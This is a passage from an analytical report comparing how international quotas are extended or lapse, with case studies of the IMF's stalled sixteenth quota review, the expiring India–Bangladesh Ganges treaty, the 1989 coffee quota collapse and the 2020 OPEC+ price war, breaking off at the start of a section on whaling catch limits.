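The staff report in the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025) sets out two conditions for the increase. Members holding at least 85% of the quotas must consent in writing to their own increases. The New Arrangements to Borrow (NAB), a standing credit line to the IMF from 40 governments and central banks, would shrink as the quotas grow, and lenders that provide at least 90% of this credit must agree to the reduction.

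As of 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78% of the quotas had consented. The other 59 included the United States, Italy, Mexico, Ethiopia and Peru, as well as Afghanistan, Myanmar and Venezuela, which the IMF considered unable to consent at that stage. The United States holds 17.42%, and the remaining 82.58% is not enough to meet the quota condition. Its consent alone would have raised the total that day to about 90.2% and met the condition. The United States was also one of the two NAB lenders that had not agreed, and the credit condition cannot be met without it either.

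The US government says it wants the increase. Lawder reported for Reuters in April 2026 that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had reaffirmed his support. The approval needs no budget outlay, because it would mostly move American money from the NAB into the quota. Even so, Congress left the approval out of the spending bill it passed in March 2026, and the request reappeared in an appendix to the president's budget for 2027. *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026) reported that the administration was still working in October to get the increase through Congress.

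### Four extensions, and probably a fifth

Members originally had until 15 November 2024 to consent. The executive board has extended the period by six months at a time, and the IMF has published a paper on each extension.

| Date of decision | New deadline | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| 8 November 2024 | 15 May 2025 | IMF (March 2025) |
| 9 May 2025 | 15 November 2025 | IMF (May 2025) |
| 7 November 2025 | 15 May 2026 | IMF (November 2025) |
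| 8 May 2026 | 15 November 2026 | IMF (May 2026) |

The board probably extended the period again in November 2026, though this is unconfirmed. Gestión's *Autorizan aumento de la cuota del Perú en el FMI* (2026) reported on 4 December that Peru's lower house had authorised an increase in the country's quota and that the Senate would debate it next. The legislators would have had little reason to vote on an offer that had expired three weeks earlier. The IMF can also be slow to publish such decisions, and it documented the first extension four months after the fact.

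### Easy to extend, hard to complete

The executive board can extend the deadline by a simple majority of the votes cast, but the increase needs consent from holders of 85% of the quotas. The United States therefore cannot block an extension on its own, and it has no obvious reason to. The procedure has become so routine that staff submitted the November 2025 extension for approval without a meeting. By contrast, New START's single extension needed both governments' consent.

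The extensions keep the offer of new quotas open; the old quotas stay in force without renewal. If the board let the deadline pass, the 132 consents would be useless, the governors would have to approve a new increase with 85% of the votes, and many parliaments would have to start over. Because an extension has little downside, it makes sense to let a simple majority grant one.

The drawback is that the deadline puts no pressure on anyone. By October 2025, almost ten years after the 2010 reform took effect, two members had not consented to their increases under it. Each extension of the sixteenth review also gives them more time. The IMF's December 2015 paper even covered increases from the eleventh review, which ended in 1998.

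A lower threshold for the increase would put real pressure on the United States, because a member that withholds consent protects the size of its quota but not its share. If every other member raised its quota by 50% and the United States did not, the American share would be

17.42 / (17.42 + 1.5 × 82.58) = 12.3%

This is well below the 15% needed for a veto, so Congress would have a strong reason to approve the increase quickly. Under the 85% threshold, Congress can put off the decision indefinitely without the United States losing its share or its veto. The governors chose this threshold in their 2023 resolution, but the resolution itself needed 85% of the votes, and the United States would presumably have rejected a version that could cost it the veto.

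The IMF quota increase is held up because the member that would pay the most towards it has not yet approved it, whereas the last approvals the Doha Amendment needed were from countries without emissions targets.

### Loans that bridge the delay

The old quotas alone would not let the IMF lend as much as its members want, so it borrows from some of them. In March 2011, a few months after the governors approved the 2010 reform, the IMF's New Arrangements to Borrow (NAB) grew roughly tenfold. In 2012, members pledged more than $450 billion in additional loans, including $75 billion from the BRICS. The IMF could therefore keep lending to Greece, Ireland and Portugal during the euro crisis, even though the doubling of quotas was still awaiting approval by the US Congress.

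The IMF is bridging the current delay in the same way. In 2020 it arranged bilateral loans with 42 creditors, mostly governments and central banks, to run until the end of 2024. In March 2024 the executive board approved an extension to cover the wait for the new quotas. The Bretton Woods Project (2024), a group that monitors the IMF and the World Bank, noted that the chair of the IMF's steering committee openly described the loans as insurance against late consent to the new quotas.

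The IMF reports that 36 creditors, with commitments of SDR 122.6 billion, had extended their loans by 29 October 2025. Seven of them agreed to continue until the conditions for the quota increase are met. The other 29 agreed to continue until then or until 31 December 2027, whichever comes first, a final date the board had allowed creditors to request. Most of the extensions will therefore lapse at the end of 2027 if Congress has not acted and the creditors do not renew them.

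Losing the bilateral loans would weaken the IMF but leave it able to lend, because the quotas and the NAB would remain. The six creditors that had not yet ratified the extension accounted for 14% of the bilateral loans, and their absence reduced the IMF's lending capacity by about 2%. This implies that the bilateral loans make up about a seventh of its capacity.

Borrowed money is a poor replacement for quotas in other ways. The IMF can use quota money at once, but it can draw on the NAB only after the NAB's lenders agree to activate it. Lending also brings no votes. China has committed SDR 15.6 billion in bilateral loans, slightly more than the 50% increase would add to its quota. China loses no influence by lending instead in the current review, because the increase would raise every member's quota in proportion. It did lose influence during the previous delay, when the BRICS were lending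 to the IMF without having received the larger shares they had been promised.

The loans also make it easier for Congress to wait because, in Nash's terms, they raise the fallback payoff of every member that wants a well-funded IMF, including the United States. Without them, Congress might have acted sooner on the 2010 reform, but the IMF would have entered the euro crisis with much less money to lend, which seems worse than slower ratification.

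### Continuity for the IMF, protection for incumbents

Some form of rollover is almost unavoidable at the IMF. If the quotas lapsed, the IMF would lose its capital, and its members would lose most of the votes they need to decide what to do. An organisation that makes decisions every week can't easily go without voting rules. The rollover has also served borrowers' main interest, because the IMF kept lending throughout both delays.

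Keeping the old shares disadvantages members whose economies have outgrown them. Japan still has a slightly larger quota than China, 6.47% against 6.40%, although China's economy is now more than four times the size of Japan's. Members last agreed to redistribute shares in 2010, and their next chance is the seventeenth review, due by the end of 2028. Preparations have been slow. In October 2024, the steering committee expected to have possible approaches to a new distribution by June 2025. By October 2025, according to the Bretton Woods Project (2025), the committee planned to agree on principles for future discussions by spring 2026. Its chair endorsed those principles in April 2026, when the United States had still not ratified the previous review (Bretton Woods Project, 2026).

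The American position could delay a redistribution further. Bessent wants future quota reviews to depend on whether the IMF needs more resources, and he said in October 2026 that it has enough. If members accept both points, they have no occasion to change the shares. He also wants a new formula before any redistribution, and members have argued over the formula for years.

Bessent says that shares should reflect members' positions in the world economy. The United States could benefit from this because it produces about a quarter of world output at market exchange rates but has 17.42% of the quotas. Several European members would probably lose more from a formula based on output. The old shares therefore protect several incumbents, and the United States, which has a veto, is not the most overrepresented of them.

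Unlike the veto holder in Nunnari's model of repeated bargaining, the United States has not used its veto to enlarge its own share, which has fallen from roughly a third in the IMF's early years. One reason is that a member's quota cannot change without its consent, so a coalition cannot take votes from small members and give them to the United States. The rollover has slowed incumbents' loss of influence without letting them gain more.

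Emerging economies may soon be able to block changes as well. The five original BRICS countries hold 14.82% of the quotas, slightly too little to keep consent below the required 85%. With Indonesia, which joined the group in 2025, they hold 15.80%, which is enough. All six have consented to the current increase, but they could block a future one that leaves their shares unchanged. The old quotas would then stay in force because two groups could each block the other's preferred change.

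### A quota that no one needs to police

An IMF quota is a contribution, unlike the quotas in the arms agreements and the Kyoto Protocol, which are ceilings that a state might exceed. A member that wants to give more can lend the IMF money, as dozens do, which other members welcome. It can't give itself more votes, because the IMF keeps the record of votes. Keeping the old quotas in force therefore does not depend on inspectors or on any government's restraint.

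The IMF is a limited guide to rollover under a ceiling because its members cannot take larger shares on their own. China was unhappy with its outdated share, so it complained, lent money without gaining votes, and helped set up other institutions. A state equally unhappy with its missile or fish quota can also build or catch more than the quota allows.

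## The Ganges treaty: a reduced share guaranteed while talks continue

The IMF's old quotas stay fully in force until members approve new ones. India and Bangladesh divide the Ganges under a treaty with a weaker default. If they review the shares and cannot agree, India must still release at least 90% of Bangladesh's share. India also operates the barrage that divides the water, so the guarantee depends on India's compliance. The guarantee ends when the treaty expires on 12 December 2026.

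### How the two countries divide the water

The Ganges floods during the monsoon, but from January to May it carries too little water for both India and Bangladesh. The Farakka barrage, which India completed in 1975 just upstream of the border, diverts part of the flow through a canal to flush silt from Kolkata's port. The rest continues into Bangladesh, where it supplies farms, fisheries and the Sundarbans mangrove forest.

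The two prime ministers signed *Sharing of the Ganga/Ganges Waters at Farakka* (1996) on 12 December 1996. The treaty based each country's share from 1 January to 31 May on how much water reached Farakka in each ten-day period. Flow is measured in cusecs, or cubic feet per second, and 35,000 cusecs is about 1,000 cubic metres per second.

| Flow reaching Farakka (cusecs) | India's share | Bangladesh's share |
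|---|---|---|
| 70,000 or less | Half | Half |
| 70,000 to 75,000 | The rest | 35,000 |
| 75,000 or more | 40,000 | The rest |

India's maximum of 40,000 cusecs is also the design capacity of its canal.

A further rule applies from 11 March to 10 May, usually the driest weeks. One country receives a guaranteed 35,000 cusecs for ten days while the other gets whatever is left, and then they switch. If 60,000 cusecs reached Farakka throughout April, an equal split would give each country 30,000. Under this rule, Bangladesh would get 35,000 from 1 to 10 April, 25,000 for the next ten days, and 35,000 again from 21 April.

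The formula adjusts to the river without new negotiations, but it does not guarantee how much water arrives. Indian farms and cities upstream also draw on the Ganges, and India promised only "every effort" to keep the flow at its 1949–1988 average. If the flow drops below 50,000 cusecs, the governments must consult immediately. The text does not settle whether the country due to receive 35,000 cusecs in that period still gets them.

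### Ninety percent while a review is stalled

The governments are supposed to review the shares every five years, or earlier if either asks. If they do not agree on adjustments, Article XI requires India to release water "at a rate not less than 90%" of Bangladesh's share under the formula until the two agree on new flows.

With 60,000 cusecs arriving on 5 April, the minimum release to Bangladesh would be 31,500 instead of 35,000. India could keep the other 3,500, raising its share from 25,000 to 28,500. The clause therefore extends the existing allocation with a cut that falls only on Bangladesh.

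If a review ends without agreement, Bangladesh gets less water and India gets more. Bangladesh therefore has little reason to ask for a review, even if it dislikes the formula. India could ask for one, reject every proposal and take the extra water. Bangladesh's loss is limited, though, because the 90% always refers to its share under the original formula. A second failed review would not cut it to 81%, as it would if the cuts compounded.

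### The guarantee ends with the treaty

Article XI guarantees Bangladesh at least 90% of its share if a review stalls, "until such time as mutually agreed flows are decided upon". The article's opening words, "For the period of this Treaty", limit that guarantee to the treaty's term. Under article XII, the term is thirty years, and the treaty is renewable "on the basis of mutual consent". If the treaty expires before the two countries agree to renew it, it no longer guarantees Bangladesh any share.

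The difference is large in April. The table assumes that the river carries its average flow for 1949–1988 and that India would fill its canal without a treaty.

| Situation | Release to Bangladesh, 11–20 April (cusecs) | Release to Bangladesh, 21–30 April (cusecs) |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty formula | 27,633 | 35,000 |
| Stalled review, 90% minimum | 24,870 | 31,500 |
| No treaty, Indian canal full | 22,633 | 20,992 |

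Over these twenty days, Bangladesh would lose 10% of its water if the review stalled and about 30% if the canal ran full. Indian withdrawals further upstream could increase the loss.

The Lowy Institute's *Ganges treaty expiry tests a fragile bilateral relationship* (2026) points out that the treaty's expiry would not automatically allow India to stop releasing water. Customary international law would still require states to use a shared river equitably and avoid causing their neighbors significant harm, but it sets no specific flow. Bangladesh would also struggle to cite the treaty's formula as proof of its fair share, because the two governments disclaimed in the preamble any intention of establishing "general principles of law or precedent".

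### How Bangladesh's protection shrank

In 1976, before it had a lasting agreement with Bangladesh, India began what the environmental news site Dialogue Earth calls a "total withdrawal" of the Ganges waters, which presumably means as much as the canal could carry. Bangladesh took the dispute to the UN General Assembly that year, and the two governments signed a five-year agreement in November 1977.

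The 1977 agreement had a stronger guarantee than the present treaty, although the guaranteed percentage was lower. It set an expected flow and each country's share for every ten-day period. For 21–30 April, Bangladesh was due 34,500 of an expected 55,000 cusecs. If the flow fell short, both countries' shares shrank in proportion, but India had to release at least 80% of Bangladesh's scheduled share, or 27,600 cusecs in that period. If only 40,000 cusecs had arrived, India would have been left with 12,400.

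India therefore bore most of the risk of a very dry river. The 90% guarantee in the 1996 treaty applies to Bangladesh's share of the water that arrives, so it protects Bangladesh if a review stalls but not against drought or Indian withdrawals upstream.

In October 1982, a month before the agreement expired, the two governments signed the *Indo-Bangladesh Memorandum of Understanding* (1982). It kept much the same schedule for two more dry seasons but dropped the 80% guarantee. In exceptionally dry periods, the governments would instead consult on how to "minimise the burden to either country".

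India and Bangladesh also planned to reach a final agreement on shares once their Joint Rivers Commission had chosen a way to increase the dry-season flow, but the commission never chose one. India wanted a canal from the Brahmaputra river, and Bangladesh preferred dams in Nepal. CIA analysts at the time thought India had "the dominant political and economic leverage". Because the governments had tied the shares to this choice, the deadlock also blocked a final agreement on shares.

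No agreement covered the 1985 dry season. A second memorandum (1985), concluded that November, covered the seasons from 1986 to 1988 and came with a separate agreement on exceptionally low flows. In May 1988, near the end of the last of those seasons, a member of India's upper house asked whether Bangladesh had proposed talks before the memorandum ended. The junior water minister, Krishna Sahi, replied that further sharing "would arise only from 1st January, 1989 onwards", according to the Rajya Sabha's *Written Answers to Questions* (1988). The two countries had no new agreement for the 1989 dry season or the seven that followed.

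Bangladesh could do little except protest. Prime Minister Khaleda Zia raised the dispute at the UN General Assembly in 1993, but the two governments settled it only after both countries elected new leaders in 1996. The joint teams that measured the flow at Farakka had worked under the earlier agreements, so there was probably no agreed record of how much water India took while no agreement was in force.

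Bangladesh's share of the expected flow from 11 March to 10 May fell from about 61% under the 1982 memorandum to about 50% under the 1996 treaty. Nash's theory would predict roughly this drop after eight years in which Bangladesh's fallback was whatever India chose to release.

The gap was probably not the only reason Bangladesh accepted less water in the weeks when it needs water most. In return, it got an agreement lasting thirty years instead of two or three seasons, and a slightly larger share in early January, when water is more plentiful.

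### No talks a week before expiry

Bangladesh's government first wrote to India about the treaty on 8 June 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Bangladesh 'eager' for India talks as 30-year Ganga water treaty nears expiry* (2026). It later set up a technical panel and asked India to name its negotiators. In October its water minister, Shahid Uddin Chowdhury Annee, called for a guarantee clause like the one from 1977, according to webindia123's *India, Bangladesh have structured bilateral mechanism in place for talks* (2026).

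India replied that the Joint Rivers Commission was the place to discuss the river. Bangladesh says the commission can host talks but cannot conclude a binding treaty. On 3 December, Bangladesh's junior foreign minister, Humaiun Kobir, said formal discussions had not begun, according to The New Indian Express' *Bangladesh 'eager' for India talks as Ganges treaty nears expiry* (2026). India answered Bangladesh's letters the next day with general assurances about a "mutually beneficial" partnership, according to Prokerala's *Looking forward to constructive dialogue with India on Ganges water treaty* (2026). The Bangladeshi news site bdnews24 reported that the reply did not mention a treaty.

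Besides water, India and Bangladesh disagree about Sheikh Hasina, who signed the 1996 treaty for Bangladesh and fled to India after an uprising in 2024. Bangladesh wants India to extradite her.

Neither government has announced an interim arrangement. However, unnamed Indian officials cited in *Delhi corners Dhaka with water diplomacy* (Choubey, 2026) said that India planned to let the treaty expire but keep releasing water on the existing terms for now as a sign of goodwill. This would be a very weak form of informal adherence, because India, unlike Russia after New START, has made no public promise that Bangladesh could hold it to.

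The same officials said India wanted at least 5,000 cusecs more in the dry season, to clear sediment from Kolkata's port and keep salt water out of the delta. If India took this during its own turns, Bangladesh's average release for 11–20 April would fall from 27,633 to 22,633 cusecs, a cut of 18%. A stalled review would have allowed a cut of only 10%. India can therefore hope to gain more by letting the treaty expire than it could have by deadlocking a review, which may be one reason it has been slow to negotiate.

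The lapse will not immediately affect how the water is shared. The treaty's last sharing season ended on 31 May, according to the Hindustan Times' *India-Bangladesh Ganga water treaty nears expiry* (2026), and the next would have begun on 1 January 2027. Even then, India would gain little from the lapse at first, because the old formula already lets it fill its canal at Farakka when more than 75,000 cusecs arrive. On average, the flow drops below that level in early March.

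In a normal year, the two governments have until about March to agree before Bangladesh loses water because the formula has lapsed. The 1996 treaty took effect on signature, so a renewal in the same form could take effect as soon as it was signed, without waiting for ratification.

### A promise from the country upstream

A party to a commodity or arms agreement that suspects cheating can usually respond by producing or building more itself. Bangladesh is downstream of India, so it cannot respond by withholding water. Disputes under the treaty go to a joint committee, then to the Joint Rivers Commission, and finally back to the two governments, and Bangladesh cannot take them to a court or arbitrator.

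India's early compliance was also uneven, so signing the treaty was evidently not enough to secure the agreed flows. Nishat and Pasha (2010) compared the releases at Farakka in the first two dry seasons and found that India and Bangladesh followed the treaty more effectively in 1998 than in 1997.

The guarantee still has some value because it makes a smaller release a breach that India's other neighbors would notice, rather than just a policy that Bangladesh dislikes. Officials told Choubey that India plans to wait for the treaty to expire and then seek more water. India could physically have taken the water sooner, so the plan suggests that avoiding a breach matters to it. This is only modest evidence, since the officials were anonymous and no dry spring has yet tested their assurance.

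The treaty also provides for the measurements needed to apply the formula. Joint teams record the flow at Farakka, in the canal and at the Hardinge Bridge in Bangladesh. After the treaty expires, Bangladesh can still measure the water that crosses its border, but unless the joint teams stay, it will depend on India for data on how much reaches the barrage. Without independent data, Bangladesh could not show whether it was receiving less water because India had diverted more or because the river had carried less.

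Bangladesh is trying to improve its fallback by other means. It has approved a $2.8 billion barrage on the Padma, as the Ganges is called there, according to The Straits Times' *Bangladesh presses India before Ganges water treaty expires* (2026). The barrage could hold back some water that would otherwise run into the sea, but it will take years to build and cannot replace water that never crosses the border.

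If article XI had applied the 90% minimum until a new treaty entered into force, Bangladesh would have had a legal claim to it in the spring of 2027. India might well have refused this in 1996, since Bangladesh could have kept most of its share indefinitely by rejecting every new offer. A minimum that lasted for two or three dry seasons after expiry would have been a much smaller concession and would have given the governments time to negotiate after a change of leaders or a diplomatic rupture.

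## Coffee in 1989 and oil in 2020: producer quotas that lapsed

The shares in the Ganges treaty will end when the treaty expires. In July 1989, by contrast, the members of the International Coffee Agreement dropped their export quotas but kept the treaty. The price of coffee fell by about a third within a month, and the quotas never returned. The oil producers' group OPEC+ let its production quotas expire on 31 March 2020, but its members agreed on much larger cuts twelve days later.

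### How the coffee quotas worked

The coffee agreement had 74 member countries and regulated about 90% of the world coffee trade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talks Try to Save Coffee Prices Pact*. Each year the International Coffee Organization (ICO) set a total for exports to member countries and divided it among the exporters. In the 1980s it aimed for a price between $1.20 and $1.40 a pound. It reduced the total when the price fell and suspended the quotas when the price rose far enough. Customs officers in importing countries helped enforce the shares, since they had to refuse members' coffee that lacked a certificate of origin.

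Holding back a little coffee could raise the price a lot. Foli (1995), in *International Coffee Agreements and the Elusive Goal of Price Stability*, cites an estimate that people drink only about 2% less coffee when the price rises by 10%.

Economists disagree about which exporters benefited. Dubois, in *The International Coffee Organization 1963-2013*, calculates that real prices were at least 42% higher in the quota years than before or after, and that exporters earned about 30% more. Dubois used to run the ICO's operations, and the comparison covers more than a century of prices, which reflect much besides quotas. Akiyama and Varangis (1989), in *Impact of the International Coffee Agreement's export quota system*, a World Bank paper, found that quotas had reduced real export revenue for all but large producers such as Brazil and Colombia. Large exporters gain from restraint because selling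 more lowers the price of their whole crop, while small exporters barely affect the price, so a quota mostly reduces their sales.

The quotas also increased exporters' stocks. The ICO distributed 30% of the total quota in proportion to the stocks each country held, which rewarded countries for storing coffee they could not sell. According to UNCTAD's *Recent Trends on the World Coffee Market* (1995), exporters held 47.7 million 60-kilogram bags at the start of the 1987/88 season. Two years later they held 64.4 million, about nine tenths of a year's exports.

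### Why the 1989 talks failed

The agreement was due to expire on 30 September 1989, and its members had been trying to renew the quotas for more than a year. Demand had shifted toward mild arabica beans, which come mainly from Colombia, Mexico and Central America. Retail sales of gourmet coffee in the United States had roughly tripled in six years, to an estimated $675 million. But each country grows the beans that suit its climate, so fixed national shares kept the mix of beans from changing with demand. American importers complained that they could not buy enough mild beans.

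More quota for mild beans meant less for Brazil, the largest exporter, and for growers of cheaper robusta beans, many of them in Africa. Brazil's share had already shrunk since 1962, and Brazilian critics thought their country had borne the costs of the agreement while competitors grew.

A second dispute concerned surplus coffee, which exporters sold cheaply to countries outside the agreement. Colombia's coffee growers' federation estimated that in the last year of quotas members paid $1.14 a pound on average and non-members $0.86 (Federación Nacional de Cafeteros' *Informe al XLVI Congreso Nacional de Cafeteros*). Traders smuggled some of the cheap coffee back into member countries. The federation argued that the amount must have been small, because a large flow would have closed the price gap. Dubois also thinks the volumes were too small to undermine the quotas. Both had an interest in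 defending the system, but the federation's argument is sound. Even so, buyers in member countries were still paying a third more than buyers elsewhere, so the American complaint remained unresolved.

The United States had supported the first agreement in 1962 partly because it feared that economic failure in Latin America would spread communism, as Foli explains. By 1989 the US Trade Representative's office spoke for the country at the ICO, and it favoured free trade.

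The members voted on two proposals on 3 July. Most exporters and the European Community wanted to extend the agreement for a year, with a separate quota for sales to non-members, and then negotiate a universal quota on all exports, with new shares. The United States, Indonesia and most of the smaller mild-coffee producers wanted to raise the mild arabica share immediately by 4.6 percentage points, to 48%. Neither proposal got enough votes. The members then adopted a fallback they had prepared for this case, which extended the agreement without its economic clauses.

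This ended the quotas almost three months before the agreement was due to expire. They might not have held until September anyway, because exporters who expected a free market in October had little reason to keep coffee in storage until then.

### From the growers' warehouses to the buyers'

In New York, Brazilian arabica fell from $1.15 a pound in June 1989 to $0.78 in July, and it averaged about $0.70 over the next four years. UNCTAD's annual figures cover all coffee and use the ICO's composite price. The 1988/89 season ended in September, so it includes nearly three months without quotas.

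| Season (October to September) | Exports (million bags) | Export value ($ billion) | Composite price (cents per pound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987/88 | 63.0 | 8.9 | 115.1 |
| 1988/89 | 71.7 | 9.2 | 105.6 |
| 1989/90 | 81.2 | 6.7 | 68.9 |
| 1990/91 | 74.3 | 6.6 | 69.0 |
| 1991/92 | 77.8 | 5.7 | 54.7 |
| 1992/93 | 77.9 | 5.5 | 58.9 |

New coffee trees take three to five years to bear a crop, so growers could not have expanded exports this quickly by planting. The exporting countries shipped coffee from their warehouses instead, much as the nuclear powers could load stored warheads onto existing missiles. In 1989/90, exports rose by 9.5 million bags and stocks in the importing countries rose by 9.1 million, while consumption hardly changed. Nearly all the extra coffee therefore moved from one set of warehouses to another, and the price had to fall far enough to make buyers willing to store it.

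The long slump had other causes besides stocks. World production already exceeded consumption before the quotas lapsed. Growers kept harvesting at low prices because most of their costs were in clearing land and planting trees, which they had already done. Several governments also devalued their currencies, which limited the fall in local prices. But these conditions did not change suddenly in July 1989, so they cannot explain the sharp fall that month.

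The Colombian federation estimated after five months that producers would lose $3.7 billion in the first year. Importers in non-member countries would save $0.4 billion of this. Coffee drinkers in member countries might save $1.4 billion if shops cut their prices, which they had barely done. The remaining $1.9 billion would go to traders, roasters and retailers.

The countries that had demanded a larger share for mild coffee also lost income. Export earnings from their type of mild arabica fell by 46% between 1988/89 and 1992/93, compared with 42% for Brazilian and similar arabicas. Colombia limited its loss to 33% by exporting 41% more coffee. The poorest exporters lacked the reserves to do the same. Uganda had earned 93% of its export income from coffee in the mid-1980s, and its coffee earnings fell by 64%.

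### Why the coffee quotas never returned

The ICO had also lost its quotas before 1989. In February 1986, after a drought in Brazil raised prices, the members suspended the quotas under the agreement's rules. They should have restored them later that year but could not agree on shares. When talks failed again in March 1987, arabica for May delivery fell from more than $1.20 to $1.04, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Coffee prices again tumbled on world markets* (1987). The members restored the quotas later that year.

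In 1987 the economic clauses were still in force, so the members only had to agree on how to use them. In 1989 they deleted the clauses, and exporters needed a new treaty to restore the quotas. The Federación Nacional de Cafeteros warned that about 50 producing countries and at least 28 consuming ones would need time to negotiate and ratify it. The members had made the same choice before, in December 1972. They negotiated a new treaty by 1976, but prices were so high after a Brazilian frost that the quotas did not operate until 1980.

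The importing countries also had less reason to agree than in the past. After the frost of 1975, US coffee prices rose more than fivefold, and the government wanted an agreement that would encourage production. In the early 1990s, coffee was cheap and buyers had full warehouses. The National Coffee Association, whose members handled 85% of US coffee trading and roasting, called for a free market.

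Negotiators tried to restore the quotas in 1992 and 1993, this time with a universal quota that also covered sales to non-members. That would have met the main American objection of 1989. The talks failed, as expected by an analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Grounds for a Price War*, who said there were "just too many sticking points". The United States left the ICO in October 1993, saying it lacked the domestic support to remain.

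In September 1993, 28 producing countries with almost 90% of the world's supply founded an association without the consuming countries and agreed to withhold part of their exports. Prices rose from less than 70 cents to more than a dollar by May 1994. Two severe frosts in Brazil that summer pushed the composite price to $1.98 in July, ending the losses that had led exporters to cooperate. The frosts also make it hard to tell how much the scheme had contributed to the rise.

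Akiyama and Varangis had predicted that prices would fall after a lapse and recover in the second half of the 1990s as production declined. Their timing was roughly right, partly because of the weather, but the recovery did not last. In 2001 mild arabica averaged 62 cents and robusta 27 cents, according to IMF data in DBnomics' *World* (2022). Robusta was much cheaper than at the bottom of the first slump, and the quotas still did not return, so low prices alone were not enough to bring them back.

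The treaty has continued for 37 years since its quotas lapsed. Its members replaced it in 1994 with an agreement that had no quotas, and they have renewed it in that form since. The International Coffee Organization (ICO) collects statistics, hosts meetings and supports projects for growers. *ICO Indicator Prices* (2026) shows that the organization was still publishing its composite price every working day in January 2026. That price no longer triggers any change in exports. Members still have the data and the forum they would need to run a quota, but they no longer have the legal power to impose one.

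### Oil without quotas in April 2020

OPEC+ is an alliance of the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) with Russia and other producers. In 2020 it had 23 members, which pumped over 40% of the world's oil. Energy ministers set its quotas in short agreements that need no ratification. The agreement in force in early March 2020 cut production by 1.7 million barrels a day, or 2.1 million with additional voluntary cuts, and ran until 31 March.

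The coronavirus was already reducing demand, so OPEC proposed to cut another 1.5 million barrels a day. The Russian energy minister, Alexander Novak, had authority only to extend the old targets for three months, according to Stratfor (2020). MEES reported that OPEC had gone into the meeting with "no Plan B". The ministers left on 6 March without agreeing on a new cut or an extension. Novak said that from 1 April no country would be obliged to limit its production.

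An automatic rollover would have continued the old cuts while the ministers kept talking. Because the cuts would lapse by default, OPEC could make Russia choose between a deeper cut and none at all. Like the threat in Romer and Rosenthal's referendums, this could work only if Russia feared having no cuts enough to accept deeper ones. Russia needed an oil price of about $42 a barrel to balance its budget and Saudi Arabia about $84, according to Enerdata (2020), so Russia could expect to bear low prices better than the countries threatening it. Russia also disliked losing customers to American producers, which had no quotas.

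The quotas broke down before they expired. OPEC countries with quotas had delivered 120% of their promised cuts in February, but they delivered only 13% in March, according to a survey by S&P Global (2020). Saudi Arabia stayed close to its quota that month, at 10.15 million barrels a day, then raised production to a record 12 million in April. On the day the talks failed, Wood Mackenzie had predicted that Saudi Arabia would not push hard to raise its output. Russia pumped 10.5 million barrels a day in March and announced it could add 500,000.

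Oil fell 39% to $31 a barrel in the ten days after the meeting, according to Hart Energy. By the end of March it was trading at around $20.

### How much was the pandemic?

The pandemic would have lowered prices even if the quotas had continued. Saudi production rose by less than 2 million barrels a day between March and April, but the producers later decided they needed to cut almost 10 million. This suggests that demand fell by several times the extra supply. The slump continued after the producers restored quotas, and the main US oil price briefly fell below zero on 20 April, eight days after the new deal.

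The effect of the lapse was clearest on 6 March, when the talks collapsed and oil had its biggest one-day fall in five years, although demand had not changed that much in a day. But traders had lost both the existing cut and the new one they were hoping for, as The Japan Times (2020) noted, so the fall overstates the effect of losing the existing quotas. Prices also rose from about $20 to $34 in early April, when Donald Trump announced that talks would resume, even though the pandemic was still getting worse (Energy Connects' *OPEC+ meeting delayed, oil rally tempered* (2020)). The lapse is probably much of the reason the crash was so sudden, though the pandemic probably accounts for most of its depth.

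### A larger cut in April

On 12 April the group agreed to cut 9.7 million barrels a day from May, more than four times the cut that had lapsed. Russia had refused a much smaller cut five weeks earlier, but the oil price was now well below what Russia needed for its budget. Rolling over the old quotas would have avoided the price war but still left far too much oil on the market by April.

Under the draft text described by S&P Global, each country would cut production by 23% from its October 2018 level, and the cuts would shrink in stages until April 2022. Saudi Arabia and Russia would both start from 11 million barrels a day, giving each a limit of 8.5 million. Because the starting levels did not depend on output in March and April 2020, no country could win a larger quota by pumping more during the lapse. Mexico objected to its share, and the others settled for a total cut slightly below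 the 10 million barrels a day they had planned.

Trump helped broker the compromise, according to Fortune (2020), and said it would save hundreds of thousands of American energy jobs. The United States was not a member of OPEC+ and, as a large consumer, had often complained about the group's quotas. But it had become the world's largest oil producer, so very low prices now hurt it too.

### Why only the oil quotas came back

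Both lapses caused large losses that were visible within weeks. Every OPEC+ member sold oil and was losing money, so all the countries that could restore the quotas had a reason to do so. In the ICO, by contrast, exporters lost money while companies in the importing countries gained, and the exporters could not restore the old system without the importing countries' governments.

OPEC+ also had fewer members to satisfy, and Saudi Arabia and Russia mattered far more than the rest. Once those two agreed, ministers could adopt new quotas within days. The coffee countries needed a treaty among more than 70 governments. But a similar number had restored the coffee quotas in 1987, so the size of the group cannot have been decisive on its own. The loss of the economic clauses and of American support probably mattered more.

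Producers in both markets could raise sales quickly, but coffee producers found it harder to reverse the damage. Saudi Arabia had used spare wells and could close them again. Coffee exporters could not take back what they had sold, and while buyers held large stocks, a new quota would have taken months or years to raise the price. The prospect of giving up sales long before they saw any benefit may have discouraged exporters from trying.

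Finally, Saudi Arabia was willing to lead. It started the price war but then accepted a limit 3.5 million barrels a day below its April production. Brazil had once led in coffee, and in the 1960s its government paid growers to destroy about 1.7 billion trees. By 1989 it was no longer willing to give up more market share to preserve the agreement. The United States, the other country that might have led, was voting with the opposition.

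These quotas were meant to protect producers' incomes, so they are only a partial guide to limits on weapons or pollution. Consumers could gain when a coffee or oil quota lapsed, which gave them good reason not to want it back. A safety limit is supposed to protect outsiders too, so it should have more support. But exporters learned from market prices within days what the lapse was costing them. There is no such price for missiles or emissions, so governments might not recognise the harm from losing a safety limit until long after it had expired.

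## Whaling and krill: conditional renewal, and shares that lapse under a standing cap

When the coffee and oil quotas lapsed, producers could sell as much as they liked, but when a catch limit set by the International Whaling Commission (IWC) expires, hunters may not lawfully kill any whales. This zero default threatened indigenous hunts in Alaska and Russia in 2002 and took effect for Greenland in 2013. The IWC's members have since agreed to renew such limits automatically as long as certain conditions hold. For Antarctic krill, by contrast, the limit on the total catch is still in force, but the rule that spread the catch across the ocean expired in 2024.

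### Zero unless three quarters agree

The IWC has 88 members and sets catch limits in the Schedule, a binding part of the 1946 whaling convention. Changing it requires three quarters of the votes. In 1982 the members adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling, which took effect in 1986. Paragraph 10(e) of the International Whaling Commission's *The Schedule* (2012) sets the commercial catch limit for every stock at zero. It also required the members to assess the moratorium's effects by 1990 and consider other limits.

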